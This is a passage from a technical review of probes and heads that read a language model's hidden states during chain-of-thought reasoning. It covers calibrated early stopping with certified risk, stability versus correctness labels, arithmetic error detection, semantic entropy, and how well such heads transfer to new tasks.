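5. Test the thresholds in order and continue as long as p ≤ δ. At the first failure, stop and use the last threshold that passed.

The table shows an example of this with 450 calibration questions, a tolerated risk of 10% and an error level of 5%. The error counts are invented.

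| Threshold | Errors | Observed error rate | p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 21 | 4.7% | 0.00003 | Passes |
| 0.90 | 30 | 6.7% | 0.0086 | Passes |
| 0.85 | 36 | 8.0% | 0.088 | Fails |
| 0.80 | 33 | 7.3% | 0.031 | Not tested |

The system should use a threshold of 0.90. At 0.85 the observed rate is also below 10%, but a rule with a true risk of 10% would do at least this well in 8.8% of calibration samples, which is too often for a 5% test. The largest count that passes is 34 (p = 0.045), and 35 fails (p = 0.064). A threshold of 0.80 would pass if tested alone, but the procedure ended when 0.85 failed.

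This strict order, called *fixed-sequence testing*, makes it valid to test many thresholds on the same questions. The procedure can accept an unsafe threshold only if it first passes the earliest unsafe one in the list, which happens with probability at most δ. The alternative, a Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each p-value would have to be at most 0.0025, so a threshold could pass with no more than 27 errors.

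The choice of test matters even more. Hoeffding's inequality, a common general-purpose bound, gives a p-value of exp(−2n(α − k/n)²). For 30 errors in 450 this is 0.37, so the threshold of 0.90 would fail the test. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, the exact binomial test with fixed-sequence testing let a learned rule save 22.7% of tokens on average. The savings fell to 13.8% with a correction over all thresholds and to 0.9% with Hoeffding's inequality.

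The binomial formula assumes each loss is 0 or 1. For losses that can take values in between, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the looser Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value, which is 0.023 for an average loss of 30/450.

A small calibration set limits which thresholds the procedure can accept. Even with no errors, p equals (1 − α)ⁿ, so a 5% error level requires at least 29 questions for a tolerated risk α of 10% and 59 for a tolerated risk of 5%. None of these questions can have been used to train the head or choose its layer.

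The guarantee is an average over questions like those in the calibration set, so a threshold can satisfy it and still do badly on one kind of question. If the questions change, the guarantee no longer holds. When Dong and colleagues applied their learned rule to a different benchmark without recalibrating, it exceeded its risk target in 18 of 44 cases. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) describes a method intended to avoid this problem, which accumulates evidence within each trace and needs no held-out calibration questions.

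### What to count as an error

The procedure works with any definition of an error, and the definition determines what the guarantee means. Three definitions are in use.

| The rule makes an error when | Answer key needed | Errors if it never stops early |
|---|---|---|
| the answer at the stop differs from the eventual answer | No | None |
| the eventual answer is correct but the answer at the stop is wrong | Yes | None |
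| it stops early on a wrong answer | Yes | None |

*Fast yet Safe* (2024), which studies networks that can skip their later layers, uses the term *consistency risk* for a risk of the first kind computed without labels. Dong and colleagues call the second kind *lost-correct risk*. Wang, Suresh and colleagues treat the third as a false-positive risk and control it.

Even without an answer key, controlling the consistency risk limits how much accuracy stopping can cost. Let a be the model's accuracy at full length, and d the largest allowed probability of stopping on a different answer. When the eventual answer is correct and stopping doesn't change it, the answer at the stop is correct too. Stopping can therefore lose a correct answer only in cases where it changes the answer, and those have a total probability of at most d. So

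accuracy after stopping ≥ a − d

In the 100 look-alike traces, the accuracy with full reasoning, a, is 0.74. Stopping immediately would change the answer in 5 traces, so the share of changed answers, d, is 0.05. Accuracy therefore can't fall below 0.69, and it actually falls to 0.71, because 4 of the changed answers go from correct to wrong and 1 goes from wrong to correct. Dong and colleagues give the exact drop in accuracy as the share of questions lost minus the share gained, which here is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. Limiting the lost-correct risk therefore gives a tighter bound than limiting d, but measuring that risk requires an answer key.

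The bound limits how much accuracy the model can lose by stopping early, but it does not measure a. With d at 0.10, the same certificate covers a model that is right 90% of the time, which keeps an accuracy of at least 80%, and one that is right 30% of the time, which is guaranteed only 20%. If the threshold is certified, the bound is also subject to the certificate's error level, so at δ = 0.05 there is up to a 5% chance that the true d is above the tolerated value.

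A threshold meant to limit wrong answers has to be set using a risk that counts them. Wu and colleagues object that such a risk may be impossible to control, because a model may never solve some questions however long it reasons. This is true if the risk counts every wrong answer the system gives. If a model is wrong on 30% of questions at full length, a stricter threshold won't bring the error rate down to 10%. Wang, Suresh and colleagues avoid the problem by counting only early stops on wrong answers, so a strict enough threshold always brings the risk close to zero. However, this takes more computation. In tests where unsolvable questions were at least as common as solvable ones, many traces never reached the confidence threshold and ran to the token limit. Wang, Suresh and colleagues therefore added a second threshold for abandoning a trace if confidence rises too slowly.

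### Wu and colleagues' comparison

Wu and colleagues' *Thought calibration* compares correctness and stability probes under the same stopping procedure. They used s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 difficult mathematics and science questions with traces written by DeepSeek-R1. They used the first 500 questions for training, the next 50 for testing and the last 450 for calibration. They ran the traces through QwQ-32B and through versions of Qwen 32B and Llama 70B distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A separate model, Qwen 3 32B, graded these models' forced answers to produce the correctness and stability labels.

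Both probes were linear and took the same input, the last layer's hidden states averaged over a step and reduced to 256 dimensions. Wu and colleagues smoothed the outputs over 10 steps. A third probe estimated whether the trace was still producing new ideas. As a baseline, they cut every trace after a fixed number of tokens.

On the 50 test questions, the probes cut reasoning tokens by more than half for all three models, and by up to 60%, with little loss of accuracy. Wu and colleagues then applied the probes for the Qwen model to AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and MATH-500, where they cut tokens by up to 20%. The probes beat the fixed budget on AIME and GPQA and matched it on MATH-500.

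The correctness probe was overconfident on both the original and the new datasets, whereas the stability probe's error mostly stayed within the chosen levels. The stability probe also saved more tokens on the new datasets. The calibration questions all came from s1K-1.1, so the formal guarantee did not cover the new datasets, and the stability probe's good results there are empirical.

Wu and colleagues assess calibration by plotting the share of full-length accuracy that remains after stopping against 1 − ε, where ε is the requested error level, rather than by using a reliability curve. A probe counts as overconfident if that share falls below 1 − ε. This test is stricter than the bound derived above. If full-length accuracy is 70% and stopping changes 10% of answers, accuracy could fall to 60%, which is 86% of the original and below the required 90%.

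The paper uses ε as both the tolerated risk and the significance level of the test. At ε = 0.10, a threshold with 36 errors in 450 would therefore pass, because its p-value of 0.088 is below 0.10, but with 90% confidence rather than 95%. The text also describes valid thresholds as those for which the test fails to reject the hypothesis of excessive risk, although Learn then Test accepts a threshold when it rejects that hypothesis. The paper's numbered procedure states the rule correctly.

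The third and more serious detail is that the printed stability loss is the absolute error. It equals 1 − f if the answer is stable and f if it isn't, where f is the probe's output. Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule, and it isn't the probability that stopping changes the answer. In the 100-trace example, an output of 0.95 would have an average loss of 0.095, although stopping changes only 5% of the answers. Replacing f with a yes-or-no decision to stop doesn't fix this, because the loss then also penalises continuing when the answer is already stable. To obtain the bound a − d, the loss must count only the stops that change the answer.

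### Why the correctness probe was overconfident

Wu and colleagues attribute the correctness probe's overconfidence to test questions that the models never solve. This is hard to accept as a direct cause, because they measure the share of full-length accuracy that a model keeps when stopped early, and those questions don't affect that share. Suppose a model solves 35 of the 50 test questions at full length and loses 5 of those when stopped early. It keeps 30/35 of its accuracy, or 86%. The 15 unsolved questions are wrong with or without early stopping, so the result is the same even if the probe is far too confident on them and stops at once.

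Unsolved questions could still matter indirectly by affecting the choice of threshold. Models may keep changing their answers on questions they can't solve, and a stability loss penalises stopping while the answer is still changing. This may push the threshold up, which would also help to prevent stopping too early on solvable questions. Scoring the probe's outputs separately on solved and unsolved questions would help to test this, but Wu and colleagues don't report that comparison.

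The correctness probe was not worse at ranking prefixes. The appendix to Wu and colleagues' preprint gives the AUC on the calibration questions.

| Model | Correctness probe | Stability probe |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 0.788 | 0.788 |
| Distilled Llama 70B | 0.765 | 0.745 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.848 | 0.699 |

On the training questions, all six values were between 0.919 and 0.950, so both kinds of probe overfitted. Question difficulty probably helps the correctness probe more, since these figures pool prefixes from different questions.

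Chance could also have affected the results, because the test set is small and Wu and colleagues ran each experiment once. With 50 questions, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 6.5 points. DeepSeek-R1 generated the s1K-1.1 traces, so "stability" there means that giving another model more of DeepSeek-R1's text doesn't change that model's answer. A model may revise its answers at different points when it generates its own trace.

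Dong and colleagues test the disadvantage of a correctness label more cleanly. They trained the same small classifier on two labels and certified both versions for the same lost-correct risk of 5%. One label was the correctness of the current answer. The other, "safe to stop", is 1 if the current answer is correct or the eventual answer is wrong, so it is 0 only when stopping would lose a correct answer. The classifier uses eight features, such as the probability of the forced answer and how often that answer has recurred.

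Over 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the safe-to-stop version saved an average of 22.7% of tokens and the correctness version 18.2%. A certified fixed token budget, with no trained head, saved 20.5%. The safe-to-stop label did better in 11 combinations and worse in 3. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, questions the model gets wrong at full length accounted for 62–81% of the correctness version's shortfall against the fixed budget. The classifier learns from the correctness label to keep going on those questions, although stopping would not lower accuracy.

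Unsolved questions are therefore a good explanation for why a correctness-trained rule wastes tokens, but a weaker one for why it would lose accuracy. The experiment also separates two choices that Wu and colleagues made together: the training label, which affects how many tokens a rule saves, and the error counted in calibration, which determines what the guarantee covers. A head trained on correctness can have a threshold certified for stability, and vice versa.

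Unlike Zhou and colleagues in their larger follow-up to *Thought calibration*, Dong and colleagues did not train on a stability label. Stability differs from "safe to stop" when the model's answer changes from one wrong answer to another, or from right to wrong.

Dong and colleagues also tried a linear probe on the hidden states of Qwen3-8B, following Wu and colleagues' idea but using the safe-to-stop label. It saved 14.1% of tokens on MATH-500, about the same as the fixed budget's 13.7%, and 18.9% on MMLU-Pro, where the fixed budget saved 31.1%. The probe read only one token at each check, which may have reduced its savings. Still, a fixed budget has only one number to calibrate and needs no training data, so it is the baseline that any head used for stopping should beat at the same certified risk.

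## Traces that settle on a wrong answer

Suppose a model has settled on B and will keep it to the end of the trace, but the answer key lists C. A head trained on the model's eventual answer should give B a probability close to 1, even though B is wrong. A head trained on the correct answer should give B a lower probability only if the prefix contains evidence of the error that distinguishes it from prefixes where the model was just as settled and was right.

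Often there is no such evidence. In the 100 look-alike traces described earlier, the model ends on B in 95, and B is wrong in 25 of those. The ideal ground-truth head gives B a probability of 0.71 in all 100 traces because its input is always the same. The head is perfectly calibrated, but a system that flags answers with a probability below 0.5 would catch none of the 25 errors.

Suppose a correct-answer head with richer input can distinguish 20 of the 100 traces from the rest, and B is correct in only 5 of those 20. Its output for B falls to 0.25 on these traces and rises to 66/80, or about 0.83, on the other 80. The eventual-answer head can stay at 0.95 in both groups if the model gives B as its eventual answer equally often in each.

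| The model's situation | Ideal eventual-answer head | Ideal ground-truth head |
|---|---|---|
| Settled on B, and B is correct | B close to 1 | B high |
| Settled on B, B is wrong, and the prefix shows signs of it | B close to 1 | B low |
| Settled on B, B is wrong, and nothing in the prefix shows it | B close to 1 | B as high as in the first row |
| Would answer B now, B is correct, but the model will switch to D | D likely, if the prefix shows signs of the switch | B high |

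The evidence of an error could be a type of question that the model often gets wrong, a step that contradicts an earlier one, or a correct result that the hidden states contain but the model doesn't write down.

### A correct answer that the model abandons

In the last row of the table, stopping immediately would keep the correct answer. Stopping every trace at that point could still lower accuracy. It does so in the 100 look-alike traces, because more of them change from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

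The LessWrong post *Sometimes a reasoning model appears to pass through the correct answer*, the source of the term "fragile correctness", forced Gemma 4 12B to answer at each tenth of its reasoning trace on 1,198 multiple-choice questions. On 179 of them (14.9%), the model gave the correct answer at some point but ended on a wrong one. The share was 12.2% on MMLU-Pro and 28.8% on the harder GPQA Diamond. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, whose method the post borrows, reports lower rates for five other models, at 4–5% on MMLU-Pro and 7–11% on GPQA Diamond. But it compares only the answer before any reasoning with the final one, so it misses correct answers that the model reaches and then abandons in between.

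Some of these lost answers must have been lucky guesses. A model that picks at random among four options at only three checks has a 58% chance of picking the correct one at least once. In the post's rerun of the questions with a lost answer, the model lost a correct answer again in 46.8% of cases, much more often than on the other questions. This could just mean that the questions are hard. In about a quarter of the cases, though, the model gave the correct answer a probability above 0.9 before losing it again, which makes a lucky guess less likely.

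A commenter suggested testing this more directly by keeping the trace up to the correct answer and sampling several continuations from there. The author replied that a lucky guess on a hard question would also have few correct continuations. That is true, but the test would still measure the continuation value at the moment when a system might stop. If the current answer is right and most continuations end wrong, stopping helps, whether the model worked the answer out or guessed it. It is hard to recognise such moments without the answer key.

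The post tried to do this with linear probes, using four labels:

- whether the answer will change
- whether it will change to a wrong one
- whether it is right now but will end wrong ("future loss")
- whether it is right now.

The first probe was the most accurate but the least useful for stopping traces, because it also counted changes from wrong to right. The future-loss probe was the most useful, followed closely by the correctness probe. Even so, the best result was only a 5.2% gain in accuracy on the questions with a lost answer. That figure excludes traces that would have ended correctly but that the same rule might cut short. Future loss also occurred in only 1,085 of 13,500 training examples, so the probe had few positive examples to learn from.

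### Two answers in one hidden state

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* gives the cleanest comparison of the two labels because it trained probes on the same hidden states and changed only the label. Gemma 2 2B added pairs of three-digit numbers with sums below 1,000, and the probes read the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model wrote its answer. One set of probes learned to predict the hundreds digit the model went on to write, and the other learned to predict the correct hundreds digit.

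The model got 3,329 of 319,972 sums wrong, about 1%, and the hundreds digit was wrong in all but one of these. Because the two labels would almost never differ in a random sample, the researchers assembled 800 sums balanced between right and wrong answers. They held out 30% for testing.

They tried four kinds of probe at each of the model's 26 layers. Three worked: a classifier with one score per digit, a small neural network, and a *circular probe*, which projects the hidden state onto a plane and reads the digit from the angle, like the hand of a clock with ten hours. These three predicted the model's digit with about 92% accuracy in the last few layers, and the true digit with over 90% accuracy. The fourth, a linear probe that output a number and rounded it, failed.

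Because the model gets half the sums wrong, these two results can't both come from the same information. A probe with 92% accuracy overall must be right on at least 84% of the sums the model gets wrong, even if it is right on all the others. For a probe with 90% accuracy, the minimum is 80%. So for most of the model's errors, a probe can extract either the digit the model is about to write or the digit it should write, depending on the training label.

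The second probe might be doing the addition itself. To test this, the researchers trained small neural networks at layer 5 to read the digits of the two numbers being added. Accuracy ranged from 88% to 100% across the six digits. Assuming independent errors, a probe that read all six digits at layer 5 and added the two numbers would be right at least about 78% of the time. But only probes on much deeper layers predict the true digit well.

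This is good evidence that the probes depend on the model's work, but it doesn't exclude some computation by the probe. Reading a digit is easier than learning to add with carries from 560 training examples, so a probe could fail at layer 5 even with every digit available. The researchers' interpretation is that the hidden state contains partial, noisy information about the result, which the probe refines. The model's errors may also follow a pattern. In the one wrong answer the paper prints, the model gives 2,745 instead of 2,645. If most errors were one too high in the hundreds place, a probe could find the true digit by reading the model's digit and detecting that the answer was wrong. A breakdown of the errors by size would show whether this is possible.

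### Detecting errors by disagreement

A program can flag an error whenever the two probes predict different digits. If each probe is right 92% of the time, both are right at least 84% of the time, and in those cases the comparison is always correct. In practice, most detectors exceeded 90% accuracy and the best reached about 95%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Comparing the two probes requires no additional training, but training the second probe requires an answer key. The comparison was also no more accurate than a single network trained directly on whether the model's digit was correct. The researchers used that network in their later experiments because it performed best. One advantage of the comparison is that the second probe also predicts the correct digit.

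One head could predict a long trace's eventual answer while another predicts the correct answer, but comparing only their top choices would miss many errors. In the 100 look-alike traces, both ideal heads favour B every time, although 26 of the eventual answers are wrong. Comparing their probabilities gives more information, because B has a probability of 0.95 of being the eventual answer but only 0.71 of being correct.

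Accuracy on balanced data also exaggerates how useful the flags would be. If a detector is right on 95% of correct sums and 95% of wrong ones, and the model makes mistakes on 1% of sums, only about one flag in six marks a real error.

### From sums to written reasoning

In the same paper, the researchers then used word problems from GSM8K that need only addition. They replaced the numbers with random three-digit ones and told the model to write each step as an equation. They collected 685 steps and again read the hidden state at the equals sign. Finally, they let the model write its steps in its own words, and tested probes trained only on bare sums of up to five digits.

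| Setting | Accuracy on the model's digit | Accuracy on the true digit | Error detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare sums | About 92% | Over 90% | Up to about 95% |
| Steps written as equations | About 92% | 80–90% | 80–90% |
| Steps in free-form text | Up to 87% | Up to 69% | Up to 72% |

The model's digit stays fairly easy to read throughout, but the true digit becomes much harder in free-form text. A probe that always returned the model's digit would score about 50% on the true digit in the free-form test, so 69% is modest. The free-form figures also come from each probe's best layer, chosen on the test data.

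In the second setting, the researchers took the first wrong equation from each response with an error, wherever it occurred, but the first equation from each response without errors. A detector could therefore use a shortcut by learning that later steps are more often wrong. This can't explain all of the detectors' accuracy, because detectors trained only on bare sums reached about 85% on the same steps.

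Telling the model that a step looked wrong rarely led it to correct the step. When the detector flagged a step, the researchers added a remark such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model redo it. With the best wording, the model corrected 11.8% of the 178 steps that the detector had rightly flagged and left all 22 wrongly flagged steps unchanged.

Results on Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, were similar for bare sums and for equations. Sums mixed with subtractions also gave similar results on Gemma.

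In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) found correct answers in hidden states on a different kind of task. The prompt assigns a word to a name (KEY1 = apple), continues with hundreds of tokens of filler and competing assignments, and then asks for the word. In a harder version, the prompt assigns several words to the same name and asks for the first. There are about 50 possible words, so random guessing would be right about 2% of the time. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B. The probe's accuracy covers only trials where the model gave one of the other words.

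| Task | Filler tokens | Model's accuracy on all trials | Probe's accuracy on the model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | 256 | 20.0% | 73.9% |
| Two names | 512 | 0% | 39.0% |
| First word of several | 256 | 6.9% | 35.4% |
| First word of several | 512 | 0% | 12.4% |

A probe on the embedding layer, before the model has combined any tokens, scored about 2%, so the final-layer probe's success can't come from some words being more common among the errors. Karim and colleagues emphasise the 74%, but the other three settings are just as informative. The correct word becomes much harder to decode with more filler or a harder question, and in the last setting the probe misses it on seven out of eight errors.

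In both studies the model needs only one short step to reach the correct answer, either adding two numbers in its context or copying a word from the prompt. A model that chooses the wrong method early in a long proof may never compute the correct answer, in which case a probe could not find it in the hidden states. Ashok and May's near-chance results on multiple-choice errors may reflect this kind of failure.

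The arithmetic probes also read the hidden state just before the model writes the wrong digit, when that state may still represent other candidate digits. After that, the wrong result is part of the text, and every later step builds on it. The probes don't show whether a trace of the correct result remains thousands of tokens later. Testing that would require the same design on long traces, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, identical heads trained on the two labels, and readings at several distances after the error.

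### Which errors a correctness head misses

Subhnil and colleagues studied wrong answers in long traces. They ran Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 35,854 hard mathematics problems, which produced 144,000 traces per model. About 20% of the smaller model's traces and 17% of the larger model's ended in a wrong answer. For each wrong trace, they sampled continuations at the start, after the first two steps and then after every second step. They count a trace as recoverable at a step if more than 10% of the continuations sampled there, or at any later check, reach the correct answer.

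Suppose the success rates at five checks are 4/8, 0/8, 3/8, 0/8 and 0/8. The highest rate from each check onwards is 4/8, 3/8, 3/8, 0/8 and 0/8, so the trace becomes unrecoverable at the fourth check. It was still recoverable at the second check, despite the zero there, because the model later reached a point from which it could succeed.

Failures fall into three types. In a *capability gap*, the trace is unrecoverable from the start. In a *near miss*, it is still recoverable at the last check. In the third type, which the paper calls a *PIT*, one step makes a recoverable trace unrecoverable. For the larger model, 53% of failures are capability gaps, 9% are near misses and 38% are PITs.

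The labels record whether the continuations were correct, not whether they agreed on one wrong answer, so none of these is exactly a trace that has settled on a wrong answer. Among the problems the model can solve, traces lost at one step come closest. Near misses are the least settled, since the model could still have ended on the correct answer.

Subhnil and colleagues trained a head to predict whether the eventual answer is correct, using the same label at every step, as in their Proposition 1. Its AUC was 0.81 for both models and its expected calibration error was at most 0.024. They count an error as missed if the head's output at the final step is 0.5 or more.

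| Type of failure | Missed, 4B model | Missed, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Lost at one step | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Near miss | 49.0% | 46.6% |

The head can miss many wrong traces and still be well calibrated, because more than 80% of the larger model's traces end correctly. The difference between the types of wrong trace is more informative, since the head misses 81% of the traces that one step made unrecoverable but only 47% of the near misses. This difference doesn't depend on the cutoff of 0.5. When an unrecoverable trace and a near miss are picked at random from the larger model, the head gives the unrecoverable trace the higher probability of being correct 76% of the time.

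The head may be treating signs of a settled answer as signs of a correct one. This is reasonable across all traces, because most settled answers are right, but it also means that, among wrong answers, the head rates those the model won't revise as most likely to be correct. Subhnil and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Other properties of the traces account for much of the gap. Adjusting for trace length, answer position, problem difficulty and the initial chance of success reduces it from 35 points to 12.5 at 8B, and from 22 points to 3.7 at 4B. The adjusted 4B gap is below the 8 points that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth counting. The initial chance of success probably isn't the main reason, since the 8B gap stays between 34 and 39 points among traces with similar initial chances.

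A second head, using the same layers as input, reversed the order. Its training labels were 1 for correct traces and the measured success rate for wrong ones. It scored the lost trace higher only 40% of the time at 8B and 36% at 4B. The hidden states therefore contain information that lets a head rank these failures in either order, depending on its training labels.

Subhnil and colleagues warn against crediting the new labels for the reversal, because the second head can also look ahead from each step to later ones and was trained on a different schedule. Its training gives a checked step in a wrong trace 8 or 16 times the weight of a step in a correct trace, depending on the number of continuations. Training the first head's design on the second head's labels would help isolate the labels' effect, but they did not run that experiment. They still suspect that the labels caused the reversal.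 By definition, the success rate at the last check is above 10% for a near miss and at most 10% for a lost trace. A head that fits these rates should therefore rank the near miss higher.

A ground-truth head's output fell little, if at all, when a trace went irreversibly wrong, although one would also expect it to react there. At 8B the first head's output was 3.5 points lower at the step where this happened than elsewhere in the trace. But outputs also vary with position, and the drop was only half a point compared with steps at a similar depth. At 4B the researchers found no drop compared with steps at a similar depth.

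A head trained to locate the fatal step did no better than a rule that always picks a point at a fixed fraction of the trace's length. The head came within two steps of the fatal step in 46.3% of the 4B model's lost traces, compared with 46.9% for the rule. Averaging five such heads beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points under one of two training set-ups.

Several details of the measurements could hide a signal. The researchers stored some token positions incorrectly, so the reading for the final step came from an earlier step in about half of the traces. They also limited each continuation to 4,096 tokens, compared with about 16,000 for the original traces, so some prefixes may count as unrecoverable only because the solution needed more tokens. Grading errors matter less, since correcting the ones the researchers found lowered the miss rate for lost traces at 8B only from 81.5% to 80.0%.

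### When every sample gives the same wrong answer

A model can also give the same wrong answer on separate attempts. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) studied this with short factual answers and no reasoning traces. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and computed the *semantic entropy*, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree and about 0.61 if they split seven to three.

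Every sample starts from the question, so this score is closer to Levy and colleagues' rerun consistency than to the stability of one trace. But like a stability head, it fails when a model repeats the same wrong answer, because the model looks certain. Phillips and colleagues call such answers "confidently wrong".

This limits how reliable a system can become by declining to answer uncertain questions. Suppose a model gives ten matching answers to each of 60 questions out of 100, and is wrong on 12 of those 60. A threshold on entropy can't separate the 12 from the other 48, so the error rate stays at 20% or more unless the system declines every question. On biomedical questions, the entropy methods that Phillips and colleagues tested on Ministral 8B could not lower the error rate to 15% without declining almost every question.

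They therefore added a correctness probe, trained on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, and combined its output with the entropy in a logistic regression. The table gives the AUC for detecting wrong answers on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
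| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

The probe's risk score and entropy have rank correlations of 0.34–0.54, so each contains some information the other lacks. For Qwen, many right and wrong answers have an entropy of exactly zero, and the probe often gives the wrong ones a higher risk. But combining the two scores beats using entropy alone for only two of the four models. With 150 test questions per model, the standard errors are 0.02 to 0.05, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

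Adding the probe can also make predictions much worse. For Ministral on medical questions, it lowered the AUC from 0.772 to 0.628. This may be because the logistic regression was trained on the same examples as the probe. The probe's outputs are more accurate on its training data than on new questions, so the regression may rely on them too much. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge this bias but consider it mild. Fitting the regression on the probe's outputs for held-out examples would remove it.

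They also caution that the results may not carry over to multi-step reasoning. For a trace, the corresponding combination would be a stability head and a correctness head. Only the correctness head can help when a trace has settled on a wrong answer, and Subhnil and colleagues' results suggest that such a head is weak in these cases.

### Measuring commitment with the answer key

If researchers measure how settled a model is by its probability of the correct answer, they can't detect a model that has settled on a wrong one. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* has this problem. Like Boppana and colleagues, it tests whether a model commits to an answer before the text reveals it, but it uses a different measure. At each step, it converts the hidden state into next-token probabilities and looks up the probability of the reference answer's token. The model counts as committed if this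 probability exceeds 0.3. The text counts as having reached the answer once the reference answer or a variant of it has appeared in the trace. The paper's alignment score is the share of steps at which both conditions hold or neither does.

In a hypothetical five-step trace, the model's confidence in B is very high from the first step, but B appears only in the last step and C never appears.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
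|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key lists B: model committed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Key lists B: answer in the text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Key lists C: model committed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Key lists C: answer in the text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the key lists B, the alignment score is 20%, which correctly marks the trace as performative, but if the key lists C, the same trace scores 100%. A model that immediately settles on a wrong answer and then writes pages of apparent deliberation can therefore get a perfect score.

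The opposite error is also possible. If the trace mentions C while reviewing the options but the model never favours it, the text still counts as having reached the answer from then on, and every later step is a mismatch. The paper calls a mismatched step "confabulated" if the probability of the reference answer barely changes there, which includes steps where it stays near zero. Confabulated steps make up 58% of the detected mismatches, and the paper interprets them as text written after the model has committed to an answer. Some could instead come from traces that mention the correct answer and reject it.

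The paper's averages don't show how much this matters. The paper reports an overall alignment of 61.9% and says that it stratifies the score by correctness, but its main table gives only one figure per model and benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B has an alignment of 77.9% on GPQA Diamond. In a separate experiment on 40 of those questions, the same model got none right before the researchers prompted it to check its work. Guessing would score about 25%, so answer formatting probably contributed to the zero score. Still, if most of the model's traces end in a wrong answer, much of its high alignment may come from cases where the correct answer appears in neither the hidden states nor the text.

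The same flaw could produce part of another finding, that alignment was lower where written reasoning improved accuracy more (a correlation of −0.42 across 35 combinations of model and benchmark). Where reasoning helps little, more traces may end in a wrong answer, and the measure tends to give those traces high alignment. The paper takes the correlation to suggest that reasoning may be least transparent where it is most useful.

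*Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* avoids the problem by measuring commitment with the probability of the model's own eventual answer and using the answer key only to measure accuracy. It found that confidence rises along the trace for wrong answers as well as right ones. As the reasoning progressed, the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers stayed about the same on GPQA Diamond and shrank for most models on MMLU-Pro. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* could also avoid the problem by replacing the reference answer with the model's eventual answer in both of its measurements. The measurements would not change for traces that end correctly, so reporting those traces separately would show which of its conclusions hold.

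## Moving a trained head to other tasks and other models

A head that does well on held-out questions from the benchmark it was trained on can still fail on another benchmark, or after the developer updates the model. A new task can change the questions, the answer format and how often the model's settled answers are correct, and each change causes a different kind of failure.

### What changes on a new task

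New questions can produce hidden states unlike any in the head's training data. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", from false ones. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But on negated statements ("The city of Paris is not in Australia"), the probes on layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes trained on the same data at the middle layers worked on both kinds. These probes classify statements in the prompt, not the model's own answers, but the result shows that the best layer on the training task may be a poor choice for a new one, so the validation data should include a second task.

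The answer format matters most for heads that predict an answer's identity. A head with four outputs for the letters A to D can't predict a numerical answer. A stability or correctness head still gives an output, but the traces may differ between formats. In a multiple-choice trace, the model may settle on and reject several options in turn, which rarely happens when the answer is a number.

The share of settled answers that are right can change without any visible sign in the trace. Suppose a head cannot distinguish among 2,000 prefixes, 1,000 from an old task and 1,000 from a new one. The model keeps its current answer in 980 cases on each task. Of those settled answers, 95% are right on the old task and 60% on the new one. Of the 20 answers the model later changes, 5 are right on each task.

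| | Old task | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Settled answers that are right | 931 of 980 | 588 of 980 |
| All current answers that are right | 936 of 1,000 | 593 of 1,000 |
| Output of a stability head trained on the old task | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Observed stability | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Output of a correctness head trained on the old task | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Observed correctness of the current answer | 0.94 | 0.59 |

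The stability head is still perfectly calibrated to its own label. But its output, read as the probability that the answer is correct, is now 39 percentage points too high, compared with 4 on the old task. The correctness head's output is 34 points too high. Stopping immediately still changes only 2% of the answers, so it lowers accuracy by at most 2 points, but the model's answers are now much less accurate even without early stopping.

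The example assumes that prefixes that look equally settled are equally stable on both tasks. This assumption can also fail: Boppana and colleagues' probe for GPT-OSS was calibrated on MMLU-Redux but overconfident on GPQA-Diamond. With a head trained on the model's eventual answer, letting some traces on the new task finish is enough to detect and correct such a failure, whereas recalibrating a correctness head requires an answer key.

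On a new task, a head often still ranks answers well even when its probabilities are inaccurate, as with the logic-puzzle probe that Zhang and colleagues applied to AIME. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found the same with a head that takes text as input. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on eight models' responses to MMLU questions to predict whether a finished response was correct. On TriviaQA, its AUC was 0.896, compared with 0.895 for a head trained on TriviaQA, but its expected calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023. Fitting a correction curve to 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the calibration error to 0.031.

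### Semantic entropy probes

Kossen and colleagues provided early evidence that labels from the model's own answers might transfer better than correctness labels. They worked with short answers and no reasoning traces. For each question, they took these steps:

1. Generate one answer greedily and save the hidden state, either at the last token of the prompt or near the end of the answer.
2. Sample ten more answers at a temperature of 1, group them by meaning and compute the semantic entropy.
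3. Label the question "high" or "low" entropy, with a cutoff that makes the values within each group as similar as possible.
4. Train a logistic regression to predict this label from the saved hidden state.

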